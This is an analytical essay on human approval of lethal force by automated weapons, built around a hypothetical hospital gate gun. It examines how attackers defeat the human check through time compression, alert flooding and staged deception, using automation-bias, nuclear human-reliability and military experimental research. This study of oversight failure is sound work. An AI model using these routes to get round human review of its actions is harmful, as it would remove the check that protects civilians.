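# Escalation to a human under attack: time compression, alert flooding and automation bias

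## What is a human approver supposed to add to a machine's lethal decision?

When lethal force requires human approval, a machine can find, track and propose a target but cannot fire until a person agrees. Armed forces use this arrangement in air defense and with some armed drones, and governments have argued for more than a decade over whether international law should require this kind of human control. Its value depends largely on the person noticing when the machine is wrong. An opponent can try to prevent this by leaving the person too little time to think, hiding the request among many others, or staging a situation that fools both the machine and the person.

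There are two common ways to divide the work: an approval rule, under which the machine may act only after a person says yes, and a veto rule, under which it acts unless a person stops it. Engineers call these management by consent and management by exception, the exception being the occasional case in which the person steps in. Military writers speak of a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". According to Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), a system with a human in the loop cannot operate without that person's input, while a human on the loop only has the option to intervene.

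The same hardware can run under either rule, so the choice between them can be a matter of policy, which can change faster than hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

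Official policy leaves the choice fairly open. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rulebook on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed definition and does not oblige anyone to approve each shot. In a targeting doctrine adopted in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees AI starting actions while people monitor, and cites the speed of future war as a reason to go further, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

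Diplomacy has not settled the matter either. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that a review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules and gave its expert group two more years. That group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but contains no test for whether a particular approval involved any judgement.

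### The hospital gate

If a machine is designed to protect life by never firing at a person, anyone who knows that rule can exploit it. Suppose a field hospital near a front line has an armed guard system at its gate, made up of cameras, a radar and a mounted gun. If the gun can never fire at a person, an attacker can drive a truckload of explosives into the wards and kill the patients.

So the designer writes in an exception, a rare case in which the rule against lethal force is said not to apply. Here it covers a vehicle that is carrying out an imminent attack which nothing short of gunfire will stop. Human rights law takes a similar shape outside combat. It permits force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) restates it. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red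 Cross.)

Under Article 22 of the First Geneva Convention (1949), a hospital keeps its protection in war even if its medical staff carry arms and use them to defend themselves and the wounded, or if sentries guard it. It is less clear whether this provision covers a mounted gun. The ICRC's 2016 commentary allows medical personnel only "light individual weapons", but the Dean Rusk International Law Center's *Critique of ICRC’s 2016 Commentary to Geneva Convention I* (2016) disputes that limit. The example assumes that the lawyers have cleared the gun.

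The guard system is not allowed to apply the exception by itself. When its software classifies an approaching vehicle as an attack, it sends a request to a duty officer and holds fire until she approves. Passing the decision up to her is called escalation, and the officer is the reviewer.

An opponent who wants the hospital to kill civilians can cause this without hacking the gun. He plants radio chatter about a truck bomb, then frightens a family into driving at full speed toward the gate in a van that matches the description. If the officer approves the shot, the system kills the family even though everyone followed procedure.

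### Why the exception goes to a person

One reason to hand the decision to a person is legal, and it applies even if the person does the job badly. The law of war binds people, and a court can try only a person, such as the duty officer, for breaking it. In the GGE on LAWS draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the position that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful.

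The other reason for having a human approver is to catch mistakes. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* describes a weapon that could engage targets without supervision, but whose operators must authorize each engagement because doctrine aims to reduce fratricide, the killing of one's own side. The van at the gate is harder for a machine to judge than a missile is. Missiles, radars and warships are military objectives by nature, in the ICRC's terms, so a sensor profile of one will probably still describe a lawful target when the weapon fires. A van becomes a target only because of what its occupants are doing with it. The ICRC working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians, and the bus has the same outline in both uses.

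A person may also weigh the same facts differently from a machine. In a lecture reported in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes on autonomous weapons, described not firing at a little girl whom he thought a robot programmed to follow the rules of war would have shot. His example shows a difference between what is legal and what is right. The story is his own recollection, and he was guessing about a robot nobody had built, but better sensors would not replace the kind of judgment he describes.

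A human approver can serve the legal purpose of approval without catching an error, as an incident in Afghanistan shows. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing on his patrol. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

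Accountability worked that day, but the check on error failed. Ramos still argues that people should make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where children, rubble and camouflaged fighters make pattern-matching fail. He adds that software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. His case supports having a machine help the person decide. It gives less support to the expectation that a person's presence alone will catch an error when every input agrees.

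### Two errors, and the approval that adds nothing

The officer at the gate can make two kinds of error. She commits a wrongful approval if she says yes to a false exception, and the family dies. She commits a wrongful refusal if she says no to a real exception, or fails to answer, and the patients die. Counting only one of these errors makes the job look easy, since a reviewer who refuses everything never commits a wrongful approval.

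A human approver adds something only if she responds differently to sound requests and false ones. Suppose she approves 95 percent of requests prompted by real attacks and 10 percent of those prompted by false alarms. Her approval is then considerable evidence that an attack is real. If she approves 95 percent of both, her approval is no evidence at all, and approving requests at random at the same rate would work as well. A rubber stamp is an approval she would have given whether or not the request was sound. Nobody can identify one from the record of a single case, because a careful approval leaves the same log entry.

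One cause is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alert came. Automation bias can occur without time pressure. The paper cites the British Post Office, where trust in a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence against the system. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants. At the hospital, it would produce wrongful refusals. Experiments can test which of the two faults soldiers are more prone to.

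### Four links

For the officer's review to protect anyone, four things have to hold:

1. The request reaches her, as a question she can tell apart from the rest of the traffic.
2. She has time to examine it before her answer stops mattering.
3. She has evidence the machine lacks, or can weigh the same evidence differently.
4. If she refuses, the gun stays silent.

The check works only if all four conditions hold, so an attacker can defeat it by breaking any one of them. If each condition holds in 95 of every 100 cases where the earlier ones held, the whole check works in about 81 of every 100.

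The most serious objection to human approval itself concerns the condition about evidence. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, asks in the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* what soldiers should do when limited intelligence links a threat to a white van and a white van appears. The usual answer is that people read context, such as timing, movement and behavior that is unusual for the place. Santoro replies that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can put them into a model. If the situation is too novel for the model, he sees no reason to expect better from one stressed operator with the same information. He proposes that institutions decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to innocents, and that operators watch for signs of general failure in the system instead of second-guessing individual shots.

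Santoro's argument is strong if the person knows nothing more than the system does. Whether this is true at a hospital gate depends on the design. It is true of an officer who sees only the system's own screen, with the vehicle already boxed in red, but not of one who can telephone the checkpoint up the road. That call may be more useful than her judgement. Santoro also points out that cues can go into a model, but if the model applies a fixed rule, an attacker who studies it can learn which cues to imitate.

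An approver's refusal can also fail to take effect. Just Security notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so a changed setting could make the officer's refusal merely advisory. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a munition that loiters before diving on its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link, so an operator who changed their mind at that point might have been unable to stop it.

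### Which link each attack breaks

Time compression shortens the interval between the request and the last useful moment to answer. A van doing 60 kilometers an hour takes two minutes to cover two kilometers of open road. If the attacker has it turn out of a side street 150 meters from the gate, the officer has nine seconds, less whatever the software needs to classify it. She still gets the request and can still refuse, but she has too little time to examine the target. Under the approval rule the gun fires only if she says yes, so this attacker, who wants the gun to fire, needs her to approve in a hurry. Under a veto rule the gun fires unless she refuses in time, so he only needs her to be slow. An attacker with a real bomb would use the same side street, hoping that she wrongly refuses. The default, meaning what the machine does if no answer arrives in time, determines which of these attackers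 benefits from delay.

Alert flooding means sending reviewers more alerts or requests than they can examine. Suppose each request needs thirty seconds of review, and the attacker provokes forty in ten minutes with cheap drones and cars that speed up and turn away. The officer then has ten minutes to do twenty minutes of work. The request that matters may sit unread in a queue or reach her in a run of requests that look identical. Flooding therefore breaks the first link and leaves less time for every request that does get through.

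An attacker can plant false evidence designed to be believed. The request still arrives promptly, the officer still has her two minutes, and the gun would still obey a refusal. The ICRC position paper lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, and an approver who relies on the same signals has the same weakness. If the software flagged the van partly because of planted radio chatter, and the officer then "confirms" the warning by reading a transcript of that chatter, she has counted the same false evidence twice. Automation bias makes the deception more likely to succeed, because even if a camera shows children in the back seat, she may not look at it.

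### Why a good peacetime record does not settle the matter

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and describes a task that goes better when the human stays out. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Long experience can justify that kind of trust, but in a launch, unlike in combat, no adversary is trying to mislead the computer.

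An attacker at the hospital gate who wants an officer to approve a false request can choose both the moment and the case. Suppose officers face 1,000 false requests in drills. In 990 of them the vehicle is a lost driver's car or a delivery truck, and the officers refuse every one. In the other ten, a speeding van matches a recent intelligence warning, and they approve eight. Their overall error rate is 0.8 percent, which would look excellent in a report. But an attacker who works out what those ten cases had in common will stage only cases like them, and against him the officers' error rate is 80 percent. The drill result is an average over cases that arose by chance, so it doesn't predict how often officers will approve the worst case an attacker can find and stage.

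Quiet months are also misleading because every request to fire is false when no real attack comes, so an officer who refuses out of habit gets a perfect record without examining anything. Her record doesn't show what she would do about a real bomb, or a van made to look like one. Santoro's alternative of watching the system for drift has the same problem, because an opponent who needs the gun to fire wrongly only once leaves no pattern to detect before the family in the van is killed.

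## How much time does a person need to check the machine?

The officer at the hospital gate has less time to check a request than the van takes to arrive. The request has to reach her screen, and the gun needs a moment to act on her answer. What remains is her budget:

*time for review = time until the last useful shot − delay in delivering the request − delay in carrying out the answer*

In that time she has to notice the request, understand it, check it against something and decide. If she doesn't have time for all four steps, she either answers too late or skips one. The step she can skip is the check, because she can still answer a request without it.

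Safety engineers make the same calculation for control rooms. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), counts the time available in an emergency from when the operators learn that the plant needs protection to the last moment at which a safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. The operators must detect, diagnose, plan and act within that time. ONR also wants a margin for uncertainty, and regards it as good practice to test whether a small delay would turn success into failure. A small delay easily could at a gate, since a van traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers about 17 meters every second.

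### Eighteen seconds at Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999 a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal and hit a high-speed train coming the other way. Thirty-one people died. The signaller's workstation logged the first warning at 08:08:29 and the collision at 08:08:50. The signaller took about 18 seconds to respond. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, criticized the delay, though he accepted that a faster response could not have prevented the crash.

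In *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, Stanton and Baber (2008) tried to determine in two ways whether anyone could have been much quicker. They first collected timings from 13 studies of alarm handling in aviation, nuclear power and process control, and sorted them by stage.

| Stage | Fastest (seconds) | Slowest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 | 2 |
| Acknowledging it | 1 | 7 |
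| First assessment | 2 | 6 |
| Investigating the cause | 6 | 30 |
| Correcting the problem | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 17 | 90 |

For their other method, critical path analysis, they broke the signaller's task into about thirty small acts, such as reading a message or moving a hand to the trackball, and gave each a standard duration. Two acts could overlap only if they used different faculties: a person can hear an alarm while watching a screen, but can't look at two screens at once. The longest chain of acts that had to be done one after another took about 19 seconds. It consisted mostly of looking and thinking, and did not include pressing the acknowledge key.

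Stanton and Baber concluded that 18 seconds was "not just reasonable, but commendable". The agreement between 17, 18 and 19 seconds is less impressive than it looks, because none of the 13 studies concerned railways, the 17-second total adds up the best times from different experiments, and the modelers knew the figure they were trying to explain. The breakdown by stage is still useful, even if the totals are far off. People can notice and acknowledge an alarm in two seconds, and they use nearly all the remaining time to work out what it means and what to do.

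The signaller also had a reason to wait. All his alarms made the same "tweet", and typically only about 1 percent of them called for any action. He told the inquiry that in every earlier overrun he had dealt with, the train had stopped within the safety margin beyond the signal. So he watched for this one to stop. A second alarm came seven seconds after the first, when a third of the 21 seconds had gone, and Stanton and Baber think he probably changed his mind then. An officer whose requests have nearly all been false would have the same reason to wait for a second sign, and the wait would use up some of the time available.

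### From minutes to error rates

Engineers who assess nuclear plants also estimate how often a person will get the answer wrong. One widely used method, SPAR-H, starts from a base error rate of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for a simple action such as operating a switch. It then multiplies that rate by eight factors for the conditions of the task, including available time, stress, training and the quality of procedures.

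The multipliers for available time below are for diagnosis at a reactor running at power. They come from the 2005 SPAR-H manual, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published as NUREG/CR-6883. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) matched each level to an interval in THERP, an older handbook that the method's developers had worked from.

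| Available time | Effect on the error rate | Matching THERP interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | failure is certain | 1 minute |
| Barely adequate | × 10 | 20 minutes |
| Nominal | × 1 | 30 minutes |
| Extra | × 0.1 | 1 hour |
| Expansive | × 0.01 | 1 day |

For stress, the manual has a multiplier of 1 for nominal, 2 for high and 5 for extreme. A diagnosis made in barely adequate time under high stress therefore works out as

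0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

or one wrong diagnosis in five. Under extreme stress it would be one in two.

The right-hand column of the table matters to anyone borrowing these numbers. In SPAR-H, "barely adequate" corresponds to 20 minutes in a reactor control room, though it also sounds like a fair description of a minute at the gate. A designer who applied the factor of 10 to a 60-second decision would greatly underestimate the error rate, which is 1 at one minute in the handbook.

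The numbers also rest partly on expert judgment. According to Boring and Blackman, the developers relied on it to match THERP's tasks to their own levels and to choose the multipliers below 1, which have no direct link to data. Multiplying the factors together assumes that they act separately, but the 1995 version of the method gives some reason to doubt this. In that version, high stress raised the error rate fivefold when time was adequate and only twofold when it was ample, so the harm done by stress depended on the time available. A later revision split time and stress into separate factors. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a newer method that the commission's staff have since developed.

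Other official figures differ widely. In a 1982 cost-benefit estimate recorded in NRC's *Item B-17*, analysts assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early part of an accident, a twentieth of the rate in the worked example. None of these figures separates wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals or allows for an opponent who chooses which case the operator must judge. They are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

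### When a designer may count on a person

Because operators are so unreliable in the early minutes, nuclear regulators restrict when a designer may "credit" an operator's action, meaning rely on it when calculating whether the plant stays safe. In Britain, ONR expects that no human intervention should be necessary for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. Germany also has a 30-minute rule, and the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association has adopted the same period for existing reactors, requiring a justification for any earlier action.

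ONR admits that the half hour does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms but don't yet know what is happening.

The American approach has been to vary the time with the event. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set how much time had to pass before a safety analysis could credit an operator's action. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports the values, which came from simulator measurements. The standard allowed 5 minutes for diagnosis in fairly common events, 10 in infrequent ones and 20 in the rarest accidents. Adding the time to carry out a single action brought the totals to 7, 14 and 26 minutes. The current edition,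 the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating and validating the time manual actions require.

Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, think it is too cautious to assume in every case that operators take no action for 30 minutes. The calculated accident gets worse if an analyst assumes that operators leave a leaking pipe alone for that long. For a break in one such pipe, the analysis for Korean plants assumed 30 minutes without operator action, while US regulators accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants were based.

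The rule does not apply to some tasks. ONR accepts that a crane driver might react to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already engaged in the task, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop the crane. A duty officer's task is similar in that she has one vehicle to look at and one yes-or-no answer to give. But neither answer is always safe, and an attacker who stages the request will make it ambiguous on purpose.

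This is also why the usual nuclear remedy is a poor fit for the gate. When people are too slow, the regulators want the plant to protect itself automatically, and ONR does not want operators to be able to cancel a safety system that is responding correctly. But an unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, whereas an unnecessary shot kills someone. The evidence on how slowly people diagnose problems applies to the gate much better than the argument for removing them from the decision.

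Outside the nuclear industry, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, covers alarms at chemical plants and oil and gas installations. A person's response can count as part of a safety function if the complete chain consists of a sensor, an alarm, the person, and equipment that carries out the response. If the company claims that this chain cuts the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10, the chain counts as a low-integrity function. For any larger claim, it has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, which include automatic trips.

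The factor of 10 fits what inspectors expect of people. In separate guidance on control systems, HSE lists 1 failure in 10 demands as typical for operator action and 1 in 100 as the best a company can claim. An operator who fails once in ten demands accounts for all the failures that a factor of 10 allows, which leaves no margin for a faulty sensor or a dropped connection. At the gate, a factor of 10 would mean that the officer stops nine of every ten false requests.

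### The gate at ten minutes, sixty seconds and ten seconds

Suppose delivering the request takes five seconds, the gun takes three more to aim and fire after she answers, and a telephone call to the checkpoint up the road takes 90. These figures are invented, and a real designer would measure them under the worst conditions available.

| Time until the last useful shot | Left for review | What fits |
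|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 592 seconds | Cameras, a call to the checkpoint, a second call |
| 60 seconds | 52 seconds | A look at the cameras |
| 10 seconds | 2 seconds | Noticing the request |

A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour covers ten kilometers in **ten minutes**, so a ten-minute warning would have to come from well outside the hospital, unless the truck was parked nearby. Even at the slowest pace in Stanton and Baber's table, the officer could handle the alarm and make her call in three minutes. Ten minutes is still short by nuclear standards. It would meet the 1994 American criterion for common events, but not those for infrequent events or the rarest accidents, and a real truck bomb is rare. But the officer has a much narrower question to answer than a reactor crew does.

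A designer may count her review as a real check here, provided that staff at the checkpoint can see the van themselves and someone there answers the phone. The HSE's typical figure of nine false requests stopped out of ten is a sensible ceiling. To claim it, the designer needs drills that include deliberately deceptive requests. A claim of 99 in 100 would need far more evidence than a few good exercises can supply.

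In the sixty-second case, the officer has 52 seconds to investigate, decide and answer. In the studies that Stanton and Baber collected, people took 10 to 45 seconds from the first sound of an alarm to the end of the investigation, which leaves her 7 to 42 seconds to decide and answer. She can look at the camera picture, but she can't complete the call. If a second request is already waiting, she has to handle both within the 52 seconds.

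In that time she can catch a plain contradiction on the screen, such as a van that has already stopped or a box drawn around the wrong vehicle. A designer may list that as a benefit, but should not put a number on it until drills at this speed have produced one. The designer should not claim that she can expose planted evidence, because nothing she has time to consult is independent of the system that sent the request. This calculation also leaves out any tendency to say yes more readily in a hurry, which experiments on haste have measured separately.

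**Ten seconds.** The fastest time in Stanton and Baber's table for noticing and acknowledging an alarm is two seconds. In ten seconds the officer could press a button, but she could not examine anything first. A designer must therefore give her zero credit for stopping false requests. She also gets zero credit for approving a shot at a real bomber, because the hospital cannot count on her to do it in time.

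An operator who approves firing this quickly adds no evidence to the machine's classification, so the safety analysis should treat the gun as if it fired on that classification alone. When the evidence doesn't support a safety case's claim about operators, ONR wants the licensee either to change the plant or how it runs so that safety no longer depends on the claim, or to reduce the claim to what the evidence supports.

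## Does time pressure make people approve what they would otherwise refuse?

With sixty seconds' warning, the officer at the gate still has time to look at the camera picture. She may not use that time well, because haste can change how a person decides as well as how much she can do. She might check less and miss a contradiction on her screen. She might follow the machine's classification more often, even when she has a reason to doubt it. Or she might say yes (or no) more readily, whatever the evidence.

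The remedy depends on which of these happens. A clearer screen would help an officer who misses information, but it would do little for one who sees the doubt and approves anyway because she is afraid for the patients.

### Less checking

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested an approval rule in a flight simulator. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. The cockpit automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilot had to consent or refuse. Each descent contained a different planted conflict that the pilot should have caught.

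*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier account of the research, describes the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself was wrong, for example an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the crew's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation did more than the pilot expected, did less, or did the job in a way the pilot didn't want.

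Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let through actions they should have stopped. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of some flight computers that delete all the altitude restrictions stored for an approach when the pilot selects a new landing runway. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only switching to a parallel runway. Pilots often overlook the deletion because they look for, and find, the change they asked for.

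The officer could make the same mistake if her approval covered more than she realized. For example, if approving a shot at the van also cleared the gun to fire at a car close behind it, she would check only the van.

One version of the simulated cockpit loaded each clearance into the flight computer automatically. This saved the pilots work, but they knew less about what the aircraft was doing and were less likely to notice the order to descend to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for instance by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed faulty. Loading clearances by hand had kept pilots informed enough to judge the next one.

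Distrusting the automation did not protect the pilots either, since they still had to know where to look. Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control was associated with poor detection, as one would expect, but so was low trust in the automation.

In Olson and Sarter's earlier survey, *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred a system that needs their explicit consent, most often citing control as the reason. The simulator results suggest that consent gives them less control than they think. The pilots were also more willing to accept a veto rule when time was short or the workload was high. A designer who followed that preference would stop requiring consent in the conditions where pilots are most likely to miss a fault, and a veto rule also depends on the pilot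 noticing the fault.

Other experiments have also found that people check less when hurried. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. In the first, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray image of luggage. People searched less when they had less time, and also when a decision aid advised them. Time pressure made people without an aid less accurate, but it did not measurably reduce the accuracy of people with a highly reliable aid. Those people still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

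That accuracy may have come from the machine rather than from careful review. If the machine is nearly always right, a person who accepts its answer after barely looking at the image will nearly always be right too. The harm from cursory review appears only when the machine is wrong, as it would be in a staged case.

In the second experiment, reported in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a machine's advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants with 12 seconds caught fewer of the machine's errors. The task matches the officer's sixty-second case well, because 12 seconds is enough to read the advice and some of the evidence, but not all of it.

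Being busy can also make people forget that they have a way to check. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) describes an earlier command-and-control simulation by Fields in which participants could contact a source to verify suspect information. Participants said they had been too busy to contact it or had forgotten that they could. The checkpoint telephone at the hospital could go unused for the same reasons, even when there was time to call.

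Olson's summary of research on judgment under time pressure fits these findings. As time gets shorter, people use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and tend to stick to one strategy. He illustrates this with the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach, which left them little time to prepare. When they were told to fly to a beacon called Rozo, they entered "R", and the flight computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles in the wrong direction. The aircraft turned toward that beacon, and the crew took almost a minute to realize that they were off course. The aircraft then hit a mountain.

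### More reliance on the machine

People who check the machine less under time pressure may still disagree with it when they notice a problem. The evidence that they also rely on it more is weaker, and some of it comes from cases where relying on it was sensible.

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, analyzed the work of 16 people, mostly MIT students, who used a computer to plan missile strikes. They had five minutes to match missiles to missions, either by hand or with a program that produced a workable plan, though usually not the best one. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving the planners 90 seconds to redo their work.

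Time pressure doubled the odds of heavier use of the program (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The quality of the plans did not measurably fall. The planner who did best under pressure ran the program after the new orders came in, accepted most of its plan and changed a pair of missile assignments by hand. Several others said afterward that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Some refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm and thought they could do better.

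So time pressure does not make everyone rely more on the program, and those who did may have been right to. The program never broke the fixed rules, such as which warhead a mission needed, so the planners had no dangerous proposal to catch. The orders also changed along with the time pressure, and scores improved from the first scenario to the second, which suggests that the participants had too little training.

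An experiment with a similar task did include bad advice. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied how much a computer should help controllers redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight, a capability the US Navy was developing. They showed 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to circle the missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with the table alone and once with symbols that ranked the computer's suggestions. For half of the students, the briefing contained intelligence that the computer's formula could not account for and that made its suggestion wrong.

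The students decided faster with suggestions than without. They made significantly more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones, so there is no sign that the conflicting intelligence made them stop and think.

Cummings and Guerlain timed the decisions but did not give some students a shorter deadline than others. Their results show that a recommendation can lead people to decide faster and repeat its errors, but not that a tighter deadline makes this worse. The designers decided that in the next prototype, software would find all the missiles able to reach the target, which is tedious work with a definite answer, and the controller would choose among them without any ranking.

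Daly's experiment came closer to the situation of an officer who has been warned about deception. His 40 participants, Air Force graduate students and officer cadets, played weapons directors aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft from which controllers direct fighters. A program recommended where to send the fighters, and the participants could accept its recommendations or give the orders themselves.

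Half of the participants read a briefing that described a recent cyberattack on the program and said tests had found its recommendations about 15 percent less effective and reliable. Daly also varied the workload, giving half of each group about two and a half times as many aircraft to deal with. Each of the four conditions had ten participants.

| Briefing | Recommendations accepted, light load | Recommendations accepted, heavy load | Trust afterward, light and heavy load (scale of 1 to 6) |
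|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82% | 84% | 4.7 and 4.9 |
| Reported cyberattack | 42% | 62% | 3.5 and 3.4 |

The warning lowered everyone's trust in the program. With a light load, it also halved the share of recommendations that people accepted. With a heavy load, people distrusted the program just as much but accepted its advice considerably more often. Daly published the work in 2004 with David Biros and Gregg Gunsch.

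This result falls short of proving that busy people approve what they would otherwise refuse. With ten people in each group, the 20-point difference is imprecise, and Daly's analysis gives a range of roughly 2 to 37 points. None of the participants had done the job before. Nobody had tampered with the recommendations, so the experiment could not measure how many bad ones people approved. If the program had really become only 15 percent less reliable, the people who rejected most of its advice may have been too suspicious, and the busier group may have been closer to the right level of trust.

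The effort each answer takes also matters. Ordering a fighter by hand took at least three mouse clicks and some careful positioning. Accepting a recommendation took one click, and a menu item accepted every current recommendation at once. A person with too many aircraft to manage had a good practical reason to accept, whatever she thought of the advice. At the hospital gate, yes and no each take one button press, so the officer doesn't have this reason to approve. She would have it if the hospital required her to justify every refusal in writing, or to find another way to stop the vehicle whenever she said no.

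*Split-Second Decisions*, a recent preprint, found no such effect of time pressure. Military cadets and officers played drone operators who had to decide whether to bomb a position, sometimes with advice from an AI system. Some of the advice was obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect or significantly change their decisions by itself.

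Salatino and colleagues describe the same drone task in more detail, with 36 participants from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. The hurried participants had 4 seconds to decide and the others had 15. Participants reviewed the details of the scenario before they saw the AI's recommendation, so they could form their own view first. This may be why time pressure did not make them more dependent on the advice. An officer whose screen opens with the van already boxed in red cannot form a view before seeing the recommendation.

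The errors were also obvious, which limits what the result can show. A person who can recognize bad advice at a glance may do as well with four seconds as with fifteen. And an experiment with a few dozen participants can easily miss a modest effect.

Together, these experiments support the narrow claim that people under time pressure use a machine more when doing without it means extra work. Daly's participants used the program more when they were busy, though they did not trust it more, and their task took extra work without it. For the drone operators, attacking and holding fire were equally easy, and haste did not make them follow the AI more.

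### A lean toward yes

Even if haste makes people approve more false requests, the number of false approvals can't show whether they have stopped telling the cases apart or have simply become readier to say yes. To separate these, an experimenter also has to count how often they approve sound requests. Psychologists do this with a measure from signal detection theory:

*discrimination = z(share of real attacks approved) − z(share of false alarms approved)*

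Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A person who approves real attacks and false alarms equally often scores zero.

Suppose haste raises the share of false alarms an officer approves from 10 to 25 percent. The table shows two ways this could happen, using invented figures.

| Officer | Real attacks approved | False alarms approved | Discrimination |
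|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 95% | 10% | 2.9 |
| Hurried, readier to say yes | 99% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Hurried, checking less | 80% | 25% | 1.5 |

The family in the van faces the same danger from both hurried officers. One has become readier to say yes but can still tell a bomber from a family about as well as before, so different instructions about how much doubt to tolerate might correct the problem. The other checks less, so she has less information to judge by. Telling her to be more careful would make her refuse more false requests, but patients would die because she would also refuse more real ones.

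Olson and Sarter's results cover only proposals that pilots should have stopped. Without a count of the sound proposals that pilots refused, a general tendency to approve could explain part of the drop in detection. But pilots missed some kinds of conflict much more than others, which points to a failure of checking, because a general tendency to approve would have let every kind through.

The drone task is a better test of whether time pressure biases people toward approval, because it mixed cases that called for an attack with cases that did not. The participants, who were officers and cadets, attacked in about 96 percent of the clear attack cases and about 2 percent of the clear cases for holding fire. In the morally difficult cases, where an attack would gain something but might kill civilians or destroy infrastructure, they attacked about 60 percent of the time. Salatino and colleagues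 report that the four-second time limit had no significant effect on any of these rates.

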